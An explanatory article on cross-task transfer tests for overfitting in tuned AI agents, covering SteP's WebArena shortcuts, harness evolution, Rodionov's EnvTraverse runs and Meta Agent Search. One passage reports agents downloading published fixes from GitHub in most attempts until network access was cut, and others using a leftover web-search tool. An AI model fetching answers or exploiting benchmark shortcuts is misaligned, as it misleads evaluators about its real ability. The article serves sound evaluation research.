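# Cross-task transfer tests: checking a tuned AI system for overfitting by running it on other kinds of task

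## What the test measures and how to read its result

A cross-task transfer test checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system for overfitting. Developers commonly improve a system by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, then changing something and running it again, often many times. Some of the resulting rise in score may come from a better system, and some from behaviors that help only on that benchmark. To tell the two apart, a tester runs both the tuned system, without further changes, and the version from before tuning on a different kind of task.

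A task family is a group of tasks that call for the same kind of work, such as repairing software or solving mathematics problems. Developers tune the system on one family, the source family, and the tester then runs it on a different one, the target family. The tuned system can be a prompt, a trained model, a network design or an agent, which is a language model that works step by step through tools such as a browser or a command line. The model inside an agent is its backbone model, and the code and prompts around that model are its harness. Developers often tune only the harness. The starting version is the system before any tuning, and the tester measures every gain against it.

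### The SteP web agent

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab and an online shop. In mid-2024 an agent called SteP led its public ranking with 35.8%, more than double the best score in WebArena's own paper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined the source of SteP's score in *AI Agents That Matter*, a critique of how researchers evaluate agents. They found that SteP contains hardcoded policies, which are written instructions for jobs that recur in WebArena. For example, several Reddit tasks require visiting a user's profile, and SteP's policy is to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works on WebArena's copy of Reddit but fails on sites that build their addresses differently.

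Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), who developed the agent, describe in *SteP* a library of 14 policies that covers at least 50 of the benchmark's 170 kinds of request. They name as a limitation that somebody has to write new policies for every new domain. Their ablations suggest that the policies' content accounted for only part of the gain. An agent given the policies' instructions and examples in one long prompt solved about 23% of tasks, compared with 15% for earlier work and 33% for SteP, which calls each policy only when it needs it. That mechanism might well be useful in other domains.

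Kapoor and colleagues write that agents like SteP would have "drastically lower" accuracy on unseen websites. This is a sensible inference from the code, but they did not test it. Sodhi and colleagues tried SteP in two other web environments, where it solved 96% of a set of small form-filling tasks and 86% of the tasks in a simulated airline system. But the prompts included examples from those environments, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the WebArena policies would work elsewhere. A transfer test would run the same agent on unfamiliar sites with no new policies, and compare it with a plain agent that has no policies.

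### Three widths of overfitting

The narrowest form of overfitting is to particular tasks. A harness that stored the answer to every task would score 100% but be worthless. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a lookup table would succeed on many agent benchmarks, which typically have a few hundred tasks. The usual safeguard is a set of held-out tasks, which come from the source family but aren't used for tuning or for choosing the winning harness, so the lookup table has no answers for them.

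Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, applied this safeguard to harness evolution, a procedure in which a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness after studying the agent's failures. They divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the rewriting, 10 for picking the best harness and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the evolved harness changed three backbone models' scores by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points, and the average stayed at 63.2%. The paper interprets this as severe overfitting to the search tasks, but the numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so a 1.4-point change is about one attempt. And in a separate experiment that scored the evolved harness on the same tasks used for the search, the average for one attempt per task rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%,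 so there was little gain to lose on other tasks.

A system can also overfit to a benchmark's conventions, and testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark doesn't reveal it. SteP's address rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that raises the score without giving the system the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The rule would work just as well on WebArena Reddit tasks that nobody had looked at when writing it, because they all run on the same copy of Reddit. This kind of shortcut is benchmark-wide, since the convention it relies on is present in both the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks.

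*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) prints part of a tuned harness for sorting text under labels. The harness chooses between three prompts by checking whether the average label length exceeds 40 and whether there are at least 30 labels. With one attempt per item, it scored slightly higher than its starting version on two of three other labelling datasets. With 64 attempts per item, where one correct answer is enough, it scored 6, 8 and 11.3 points lower on the three datasets. The experiment does not isolate the thresholds as the cause, but it shows that whether a tuned system comes out ahead in a transfer test can depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

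The broadest kind of overfitting is to a task family. Tuning on software repair might produce a harness that reproduces each bug before changing the code and reruns the tests afterwards. This is good practice in any repository but doesn't help with a geometry problem. Held-out repair tasks and a second repair benchmark would both show the full gain. Kapoor and colleagues consider an agent that does well on Python but cannot program in any other language, and say that whether this matters depends on the agent's purpose.

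Testing on a target family can expose both of the wider kinds of overfitting, because neither an address rule for Reddit nor a routine for reproducing bugs helps with mathematics. A tester cannot tell from a poor result which kind is responsible. To find out, the tester needs another benchmark from the source family, where real repair skill should still help but the first benchmark's conventions should not. The two benchmarks may happen to share a convention, though, and a shortcut based on it would then work on both.

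### Method overfitting

The problem is older than language models. In *On method overfitting*, Falkenauer (1998) responded to a paper by Ian Gent on bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. He criticized the habit of concentrating on one set of benchmark problems, which he thought easily led to publications of limited practical use. Gent (1999), in *A Response to "On method overfitting"*, replied that general methods can overfit to benchmarks too. His point matters for transfer tests because the systems being tested are usually claimed to be general.

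Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the term "method overfitting" into reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Method overfitting means that the learning method itself is too closely fitted to one problem, whereas in ordinary data overfitting the learned function follows a small sample of data too closely. Their extreme case uses Mountain Car, a standard exercise with a known best solution. Somebody could submit a "learning algorithm" that plays this solution from the first episode and never changes it. No other algorithm could beat its score, even though it cannot learn anything.

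To remedy this, they proposed replacing the single problem with a distribution of problems and drawing a new one for every run, such as hovering a helicopter in an unknown wind. They acknowledged that an agent customised to many versions of the Mountain Car problem may still fail on other tasks. Two years later, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) distinguished data overfitting, which is poor performance on new data from the same environment, from environment overfitting, which is poor performance in other environments that the designer also cares about. They used "overfitting" only for customising an agent to the evaluation at the expense of that intended range of environments. They used "fitting" for customising it to the range itself at the expense of everything outside it. On this usage, a repair agent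 is fitted if it is sold for repair, but may be overfitted if it is offered as evidence of general improvement.

Reinforcement learning also had an early version of the test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform for evaluating general agents on Atari 2600 video games. Bellemare and colleagues used five games, including Space Invaders and Seaquest, for all parameter tuning and design changes, then evaluated on 50 others drawn at random. The agents learned each new game from scratch, so only the method and its settings carried over. But *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that later researchers sometimes chose settings using the whole suite, and in some cases tuned them separately for each game.

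### What a benchmark should hold out

Kapoor and colleagues addressed the same concern with a rule for benchmark designers. The more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the material available for tuning. They distinguished four levels of generality and sorted 17 agent benchmarks among them.

| Level of generality | What the benchmark covers | What designers should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout, 2024 |
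|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions | Further samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that alters its layout | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

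The count was lenient because it gave credit to benchmarks whose designers had only announced a holdout. It also involved some guessing, because many papers did not make clear how general the benchmark was meant to be. Seven of the 17 benchmarks, including WebArena, had no holdout and no stated plan for one. Mind2Web, the domain-general benchmark that passed, held out two whole categories of website.

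Some developers have tested more strictly since 2024. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), for example, reports results on held-out tasks and separately on five benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of tuning. A cross-task transfer test similarly fills the bottom row of the table, using an existing benchmark from elsewhere as the withheld domain.

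### Gain and share of gain kept

The gain on any set of tasks is the tuned system's score minus the starting version's score on the same tasks. A gain of 6 points on the target family is hard to judge alone, because 6 points may be a lot on one benchmark and very little on another. Whiteson and colleagues made a similar point in 2011 when they noted that an average of mixed Celsius and Fahrenheit readings is meaningless. The gain therefore has to be compared with the gain of a system tuned directly on the target family from the same starting version.

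Let *B* be the starting version's score on the target family, *S* the score of the source-tuned system there, and *T* the score of a system tuned on the target family itself. Then:

share of gain kept = (*S* − *B*) / (*T* − *B*)

For example, a hypothetical harness might start at 40% on software repair and 30% on mathematics. After tuning on repair, it scores 55% on held-out repair tasks and 36% on mathematics. A second copy, tuned on mathematics with the same budget, scores 42% on held-out mathematics problems. The repair-tuned harness gained 6 points on mathematics and direct tuning gained 12, so its share of gain kept is 6/12, or one half. Dividing by the 15 points gained on repair would give 0.4, but that ratio mixes scores from two different scales.

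The share can exceed 1 if tuning on other tasks works better than tuning directly on the tested one. It falls below zero when the tuned system scores lower than its starting version, which is called negative transfer. When direct tuning gains almost nothing, the share is meaningless because its denominator is close to zero. Noise is a more common problem. If the invented test used 100 mathematics problems, the 6-point gain is six problems, while the standard error of the difference is between 6 and 7 points if the two runs are independent. The share of one half would then be little better than a guess. Calculating the share also means paying for a second tuning run, and without one an evaluator can report only the raw gain.

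### Why the source gain needs fresh tasks

A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, which reflects both ability and luck. Suppose a search tries twenty equally good harnesses, each with a 50% chance of success on each of 50 tasks. The best of the twenty will score about 63% by luck alone, but its expected score on any retest is 50%. If the tester counts those extra 13 points as the source gain and then finds no gain on the target family, the result will look like a skill that failed to transfer, even though the chosen harness was no better than the others.

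Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn measured this selection effect for ordinary classifiers in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Each search tried 250 configurations and kept the one with the best accuracy on a validation set. With Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, the winner's validation accuracy exceeded its accuracy on unseen test data by an average of 3.3 points over 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 points over 19 datasets with more classes. Part of this excess came from keeping the luckiest of many candidates. Another part came from adaptation, as the search moved towards configurations that suited the quirks of the validation set. They found evidence of this adaptation in 41 of the 48 datasets. Harness evolution also adapts to earlier results. Its excess could be larger, since agent benchmarks are often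 smaller than these validation sets, or smaller, if the search tries only a few candidates.

Running the winner again on the same tasks removes the effect of lucky runs but not the fit to those tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a harness with GPT-5.4 as the backbone model, froze it, and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. The gain was 8.0 points on the tasks used for evolution and 3.4 points on held-out ones. Lucky runs of GPT-5.4 cannot explain the difference, because every run was new. Fit to the tasks could explain it, but so could chance, because the paper's overall scores imply that only about a tenth of the tasks were used for evolution. Either way, the 3.4-point gain is the one to compare with a gain on another family of tasks.

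The tasks used to pick the final system also can't be reused to test it. Igel (2013), in *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems*, lists overfitting in that last selection as a separate source of lost performance. *T* in the formula should likewise be measured on tasks that weren't used for tuning. Scoring a target-tuned system on its own tuning tasks inflates the denominator and makes the share of gain kept look too small.

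### Reading the outcome

Even a clean gain on both families may arise because the tuned system makes more attempts at each task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues matched the accuracy of elaborate agents by retrying a plain model up to five times with gradually more random sampling. Wang and colleagues found that five independent attempts with an untouched harness, keeping any that passed the tests, solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks on average, compared with 69.7% for the evolved harness. For a fair comparison, the starting version should therefore have the same budget.

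In the table below, "no gain" means no gain that stands out from the noise, and "loss" means negative transfer.

| Held-out source tasks | Target family | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | A general improvement; a convention common to both benchmarks; more attempts or computing per task |
| Gain | No gain | Skill that belongs to the source family; a benchmark-wide shortcut; a target benchmark too small, too easy or too hard to register a gain |
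| Gain | Loss | Specialisation that costs performance elsewhere; source-benchmark rules that misfire on the target, for instance on answer format |
| No gain | Gain | A general improvement that the source benchmark is too small or too nearly solved to register; more attempts per task; chance |
| No gain | No gain | A tuning score made of memorised tasks or lucky selection; a real improvement too small for either test |
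| No gain | Loss | Rules fitted to particular tuning tasks that do harm on other work; added complexity that gets in the way; chance |

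## One unchanged agent on six benchmarks: how a test is assembled

Testers mostly build transfer tests from benchmarks that other people have published, rather than writing new tasks. These benchmarks usually have incompatible interfaces; for example, one might require a repaired code repository and another a sequence of moves in a game. Exgentic, an evaluation of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues (2026), handles this with wrappers, which translate between an agent and a benchmark. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes Exgentic as the closest precedent for his own experiments. Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures (in effect, five harnesses) and five backbone models across six benchmarks, without writing task-solving code for any particular benchmark. Among closed-source models, the backbone explained more of the variation in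 overall performance than the architecture did, but architecture still mattered within a given model. Some agents failed because they stopped too early.

Exgentic mainly compares finished agents with each other. Rodionov's experiments add the starting version that a transfer test needs.

### EnvTraverse

Rodionov's framework, EnvTraverse, gives every benchmark the same interface. At the start, the agent receives a text explaining the task, goal and available actions, sometimes with extra files. It then sends actions in JSON, a structured text format, and gets back files and a signal indicating whether the session is over. The benchmark's side of the interface handles everything specific to that benchmark.

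The agent consists of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a small script that prompts it. Rodionov compared two versions that differ in a single instruction. Baseline tells Codex to continue until it has completed the task. Stop-and-report tells it to continue while it is confident, and to stop and report any problem. Nobody reads the report, and the script only reminds Codex of the goal and tells it to carry on.

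The source family is ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Rodionov developed the new instruction on these games. The target families are the grid labyrinths of AGI Maze and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. He did not use AGI Maze scores to choose the instruction. A full run covered 25 games, 106 labyrinths or 89 command-line tasks, and most of the averages below come from three runs. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze are higher when the agent finishes in fewer actions, while the Terminal-Bench score is the percentage of tasks solved.

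| Backbone model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 → 34.9 | 50.9 → 51.6 | 79.4 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 → 52.4 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 82.8 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 → 77.3 | 60.4 → 63.3 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 71.9 | 86.9 → 85.4 |

The instruction seems to help in the labyrinths too. In a second AGI Maze setting, where the agent first played seven tutorials, its score rose by between 2.5 and 5.2 points in three cases and fell by 0.2 in the fourth. On Terminal-Bench the average change is 0.7 points, less than one task. The gain therefore carried over to the labyrinths, which are turn-based games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but not detectably to the less similar tasks in Terminal-Bench. Rodionov reports no results on held-out ARC-AGI-3 games, so some of the gain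 on that benchmark may come from overfitting to the public games.

### Choosing the targets and freezing the system

How much a test can reveal depends on how different the target task is from the source task. In *VeRO* (2026), a coding agent optimised other agents on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that require browsing and other tools. The evaluation then used 87 held-out GAIA questions, 890 from FACTS Search and 45 from SimpleQA. All three sets have questions with short factual answers, so they can expose habits that only suit GAIA but are weak evidence of whether the agent got better at, for example, repairing software. The SimpleQA score is also very coarse, since each question is worth 2.2 percentage points.

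The target benchmark must also leave room for improvement. Baseline already solved 87% of Terminal-Bench with the strongest model setting, so no instruction could have added more than 13 percentage points. Some tuned systems cannot run on the target. Rodionov also tested agents with built-in rules for restarting a lost ARC-AGI-3 game, but he could score them only on that benchmark because a command line has no equivalent of restarting a lost game.

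Before looking at any target scores, the tester should freeze the code, prompts, tools, backbone model and reasoning effort. Using a harness with the same name isn't enough. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three entries on the SWE-bench software-repair leaderboard that paired the same harness with the same model on different dates. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks.

The tester also has to pick one version of the tuned system before running the transfer test. *VeRO* reports the largest gain over the starting agent across all rounds of optimisation. Taking the largest gain on a target benchmark in the same way would again favour versions that scored well by luck.

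Even when the system is frozen, the agent can write scripts or notes while it works, and a general agent may well need to. But notes that persist from one target task to the next are a kind of tuning on the target. Rodionov therefore gave every task a fresh workspace, except in the tutorial setting, whose purpose was to carry experience forward.

### Wrapping the interfaces

A poor adapter can make a good harness score badly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a coding benchmark by Zheng and colleagues on which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who tried only the minimal adapter would have concluded that the harness transfers badly.

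Smaller design choices may matter too. Rodionov's Terminal-Bench wrapper has no action that runs a command and waits for it to finish, so the agent types into a terminal and reads the screen later. Terminal-Bench itself lets custom agents execute commands directly. Rodionov did not test whether this restriction lowers the scores. It applied to both of his versions, so the comparison between them is fair, but a harness tuned to run commands directly could lose its gain here because of the wrapper rather than overfitting.

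Some benchmarks also come with their own agent loop, and a wrapper that uses it replaces part of the harness under test. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes four such loops. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching between them changed GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks in a single trial.

The opposite mistake is to put the adaptation into the wrapper. Rodionov's description of ARC-AGI-3 includes instructions for the agent to look at the images and to send a reset command after losing, along with a note that later levels usually extend earlier ones. These hints don't reveal the rules of any particular game, but they are still advice about the benchmark.

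In one experiment, Rodionov told Codex not to reset the game and had the script reset it after every loss, as the description already recommended. This raised the score by 2.4 to 11.1 points over Stop-and-report, a larger gain in all four model settings than Stop-and-report had made over Baseline. Rodionov put the rule in the agent's script and labelled the result as specific to ARC-AGI-3. If he had put the same few lines in the wrapper, the agent would have scored just as well and looked general.

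It therefore helps to publish the wrapper and to write it without reference to the tuned system. A tester can also run a benchmark's own reference agent with and without the wrapper. If the scores differ a lot, the wrapper is probably changing the task.

Wrappers also have to block shortcuts to the answers. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Rodionov disabled Codex's web search but later found that another tool still offered it. Agents had tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 task attempts, and he dropped the five affected runs.

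### The starting version and its budget

The starting version has to run in the same wrapper and under the same conditions as the tuned version. A published score can't substitute for this run, because it reflects someone else's interface and settings. Rodionov reran even his own earlier ARC-AGI-3 agent instead of reusing its old results.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange. With tokens weighted roughly by price, Stop-and-report used between 2% and 52% more than Baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and between 7% and 40% more on AGI Maze. Rodionov acknowledges that his experiments cannot separate the effect of better use of information from that of extra computing. But using more extra tokens did not always bring larger gains. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort gained 6.5 points with less than 2% more tokens, while GPT-5.5 at the same effort gained only 1.9 points with 25% more. I would expect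 a closer relationship if extra computing were the whole explanation, although three runs per setting are not many.

The simplest remedy is a common limit on tokens, steps or time. The tester then has to decide how to score an attempt that reaches the limit. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) points out that scoring every overrun as zero does not distinguish harnesses that cannot do a task from those that are too slow. Rerunning the attempts with a longer limit can show which is the case. In one comparison by Liu and Han, the coding harness OpenCode had a much shorter time limit than Claude Code, and nine of its attempts hit that limit. With the longer limit none did, but the number of tasks solved changed by only one.

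### Repeating the runs

Liu and Han tested whether swapping the harness changes results more than rerunning the same one, using seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median, from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

A single run can produce a convincing but false result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 repair tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, while a test with 45 tasks has only about a 50%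 chance of detecting a 13-point difference.

Several of the differences Rodionov reports are much smaller than these. On Terminal-Bench, Baseline with GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort scored 85.4%, 87.6% and 79.8% in three identical runs. With GPT-5.5 at the same effort, Stop-and-report was 0.9 points ahead, but it would have been 0.4 points behind if Rodionov had kept the run he dropped because of web search. He was right to drop it, since his rule didn't depend on the scores, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion either way.

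### Combining scores on different scales

A tester cannot simply average gains from different scales, and even within one benchmark the choice of scale can decide which version wins. In AGI Maze, an agent that solves a labyrinth in *a* actions, when the official budget is *m*, receives

100 × min{1, (0.7*m* / *a*)²}

and an unsolved labyrinth scores zero. Using exactly the official budget therefore earns 49 points. Rodionov settled on this score while analysing the results, and he reports what happens with factors other than 0.7. For GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort after the tutorials, a factor of 0.6 puts Stop-and-report ahead by 47.9 to 47.7, while 0.8 puts Baseline ahead by 67.1 to 65.8. Choosing the scale before seeing the results avoids this problem.

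The share of gain kept puts every target on a common scale, but it requires a separate tuning run for each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical model of the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. It estimates separate contributions from the AI model, the harness, the benchmark, the task and their interactions. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 85% to 95% is about three times as large as a rise from 45% to 55%.

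Hardy and colleagues fitted this to nine benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking of models with rankings on four others. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 when models were ranked by their mean score. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

They also estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Extra tasks from the same benchmark can't replace this variety, because they repeat any advantage that benchmark gives a particular model. The same should apply to tuned harnesses, which suggests using several small target benchmarks rather than one large one. Reports should still give the gain on each target, since a good average can hide a loss on one of them.

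### Backbone against harness

A weak harness can still score well if the backbone model is strong. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists software-repair scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, a harness of about 100 lines scored 76.8% and a much more complex one scored 77.6%.

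Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. Rodionov's specialised ARC-AGI-3 agent beat Stop-and-report by 18.3 points with the weakest model setting and by 6.9 with the strongest. But Stop-and-report was 65 points short of a full score with the weakest setting and only 9 short with the strongest, so the specialised agent recovered 28% of the missing points in the first case and 76% in the second. By that measure, the harness mattered more with the better model. Also running the test with a weaker model makes differences between harnesses easier to see, though a weak model may introduce other problems. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps between harnesses of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen.

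Studies disagree about whether the backbone model or the harness matters more overall. Exgentic found that the model did. Hardy and colleagues could not tell which had the larger general effect, but estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they solve. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* found a median spread of 15.6 points between harnesses using the same model and 12.0 between models in the same harness, though the teams behind the entries also differed. These results depend heavily on which systems a study includes, since including one very weak model will make the choice of model look decisive.

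In a transfer test, the tuned and starting versions need the same backbone. Moving from the weakest to the strongest model setting raised Baseline's ARC-AGI-3 score by 62 points, which would hide the effect of any instruction in Rodionov's study.

### Changing the backbone instead of the tasks

Some papers use "transfer" for a different experiment, in which the tasks stay the same and the backbone changes. The HarnessCompass experiment was one, and *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller example. In its method, a coding agent repeatedly edits a harness and keeps a written record of which edits it believes help. The agent predicts the outcome before each trial and corrects the record afterwards. A control used the same procedure without the record.

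Chen and colleagues tuned both harnesses on 40 GAIA tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the backbone model. They tested the harnesses on 99 held-out GAIA tasks, first with the same model and then with gpt-5.6-luna.

| Backbone model | Starting harness | Control | Belief-Calibrated Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% | 34.3% | 49.5% |
| gpt-5.6-luna, high effort | 58.6% | 47.5% | 65.7% |
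| gpt-5.6-luna, medium effort | 55.6% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| gpt-5.6-luna, low effort | 44.4% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

The gain over the starting harness fell from 21 points to between 1 and 7 after the model swap. Each figure comes from one run, and one task is worth about a point, so the gain at medium effort amounts to a single task. The experiment tests whether the harness suits only the model it was developed with. It cannot detect a benchmark-wide shortcut, because such a shortcut would work equally well with either model.

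On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the tuned harness depended on the original model in a different way. It fed all of the agent's notes back at every step. This worked with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but after the swap, gpt-5.6-luna wrote longer notes, and at high effort they overflowed its context window on 99 of 372 tasks. The tuned harness scored 51.6%, compared with 55.6% for the starting version. On the 273 tasks that every harness completed, the tuned harness scored 70.3% and the starting version 59.0%, but that comparison leaves out the tasks on which the notes overflowed.

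## Agents designed on mathematics and run on reading tasks: Meta Agent Search

Rodionov's gains were small enough for noise to hide, but Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) reported much larger ones in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They had a language model design agents for school mathematics problems, then ran the best three on reading comprehension and other kinds of question. They also ran a separate search on each of the other benchmarks, which produced the directly tuned systems needed to calculate the share of gain kept.

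### The search loop

Meta Agent Search keeps an archive of agents and their scores, starting with seven hand-made agents. One of these, chain-of-thought, asks the model to reason step by step. Another, self-consistency, combines five such answers. A third, LLM Debate, has copies of the model argue in different roles for two rounds.

In each round of the search, a language model called the meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. It reviews its draft twice to check that the design is new and the code is correct. The search program then scores the agent on validation questions and adds it to the archive. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. A short framework handles basic jobs such as calling a model, and the meta agent writes everything else, including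 the prompts and the code that sets the number of model calls.

Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages, DROP has questions about a passage, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each search used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions, except the GPQA search, which used 32 and 166.

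The scores are now dated. GPT-4o was the meta agent, but the agents it wrote ran on the older GPT-3.5 to save money. Even in 2024, their advantage depended on the model. Three agents that the search found for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, all beat the best hand-made agent on GPT-3.5. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only one was still well ahead, scoring 48.3% against 39.3% for the best hand-made agent. The other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%. The method remains relevant, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, builds on it.

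### What carried over from mathematics

The table compares the three best MGSM agents with the hand-made ones and with agents from a search on each target. DROP scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The 95% intervals are about ±1 point on DROP and ±3 points elsewhere.

| Agent | MGSM | DROP | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent on each benchmark | 39.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
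| LLM Debate, the best hand-made agent on MGSM | 39.0 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 31.4 |
| Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture (found on MGSM) | 53.4 | 70.4 | 62.4 | 28.6 |
| Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop (found on MGSM) | 50.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 28.7 |
| Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop (found on MGSM) | 47.4 | 71.9 | 64.8 | 29.9 |
| Best agent from a search on each benchmark | 53.4 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |

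The three agents outscored hand-made agents on other mathematics benchmarks. They scored between 64.5% and 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems in English, where the best hand-made agent scored 43.6%. Their leads were only 0.6 to 4.1 points on two easier sets, where hand-made agents already reached 78.5% and 89.2%.

The gain on DROP is also clear, since all three agents beat the best hand-made one by at least 4.6 points, far more than the interval. They also scored slightly higher than the 69.1 reached by a prompt that an optimiser had tuned on DROP itself. Hu and colleagues present this as transfer to a dissimilar domain, but DROP may be closer to mathematics than "reading comprehension" suggests. Their example question gives the numbers of immigrants in Bahrain by nationality and asks which two nationalities had the same number. Checking figures carefully would help with that question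 as well as with a mathematical word problem.

To calculate the share of gain kept, one has to choose a starting version, and this search began from seven. With the best hand-made agent on DROP as the baseline, the three agents kept 34%, 34% and 45% of the gain:

(70.4 − 65.8) / (79.4 − 65.8) = 4.6 / 13.6 ≈ 0.34

(71.9 − 65.8) / (79.4 − 65.8) = 6.1 / 13.6 ≈ 0.45

This baseline is strict because it is the best of seven, chosen after seeing the DROP scores. Someone who had seen only the mathematics results would have chosen LLM Debate, which scored 60.6 on DROP. With LLM Debate as the baseline, the shares rise to between 52% and 60%.

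The score for agents designed on DROP itself is also uncertain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the DROP search with an empty archive, the best agent scored 73.9 instead of 79.4. Using that lower score and the strict baseline, the agents designed on mathematics kept between 57% and 75% of the gain. We can safely conclude that a good part of the gain carried over, but we can't give a precise figure.

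### The claim of consistent superiority

Hu and colleagues write that the found agents "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains", but the MMLU scores don't support this. Only one of the three found agents beat the best hand-made agent, by 1.1 points. The one with the highest mathematics score did worse on MMLU than all seven hand-made agents. The three averaged 64.7%, compared with 65.0% for the hand-made agents.

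The paper bolds every score that falls within the interval of the best one. By that rule, six of the seven hand-made agents tie with the best transferred agent on MMLU, which leads to the same conclusion.

The GPQA results, in an appendix, are slightly worse. All three found agents scored below the best of the seven hand-made agents, and two beat only one of the seven. The wording there is more careful, stating that the found agents "outperform or match" the hand-made ones. "Match" is fair for both MMLU and GPQA, since the differences are mostly within the noise.

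On MMLU, the agents designed on mathematics kept −95%, 30% and −30% of the gain from direct search. These figures mean little because that gain was only 3.7 points, about as much as the uncertainty in a single score.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains on MMLU and GPQA were small because GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer many of the questions. Rearranging the calls to a model cannot supply missing facts. In mathematics and reading, more of the errors may be slips that can be caught by rechecking the answer. If so, MMLU and GPQA were poor targets for a transfer test with GPT-3.5, because even an agent designed for them had little to gain.

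### Extra computation as a rival explanation

The discovered agents might also score higher simply because they call the model more often, which could raise scores on any benchmark where repeated checking helps. The archive records each agent's score but not its cost, so it does not steer the meta agent towards cheaper designs.

Some of the found agents are certainly expensive. The paper prints the code of one from the GPQA search, in which four "experts" each answer the question, review one another's answers and revise their own before a final call picks the result. That makes 21 calls per question:

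4 answers + 12 reviews + 4 revisions + 1 decision = 21

The best ARC agent can make about 40 calls. Chain-of-thought makes one call, and self-consistency samples five answers. But one agent from the mathematics search makes only three calls, to describe the problem as a picture or diagram, check the description and solve the problem. The appendices don't include the code of the three agents in the transfer test. Their names suggest several roles and rounds of feedback, but that is weak evidence of how many calls they make.

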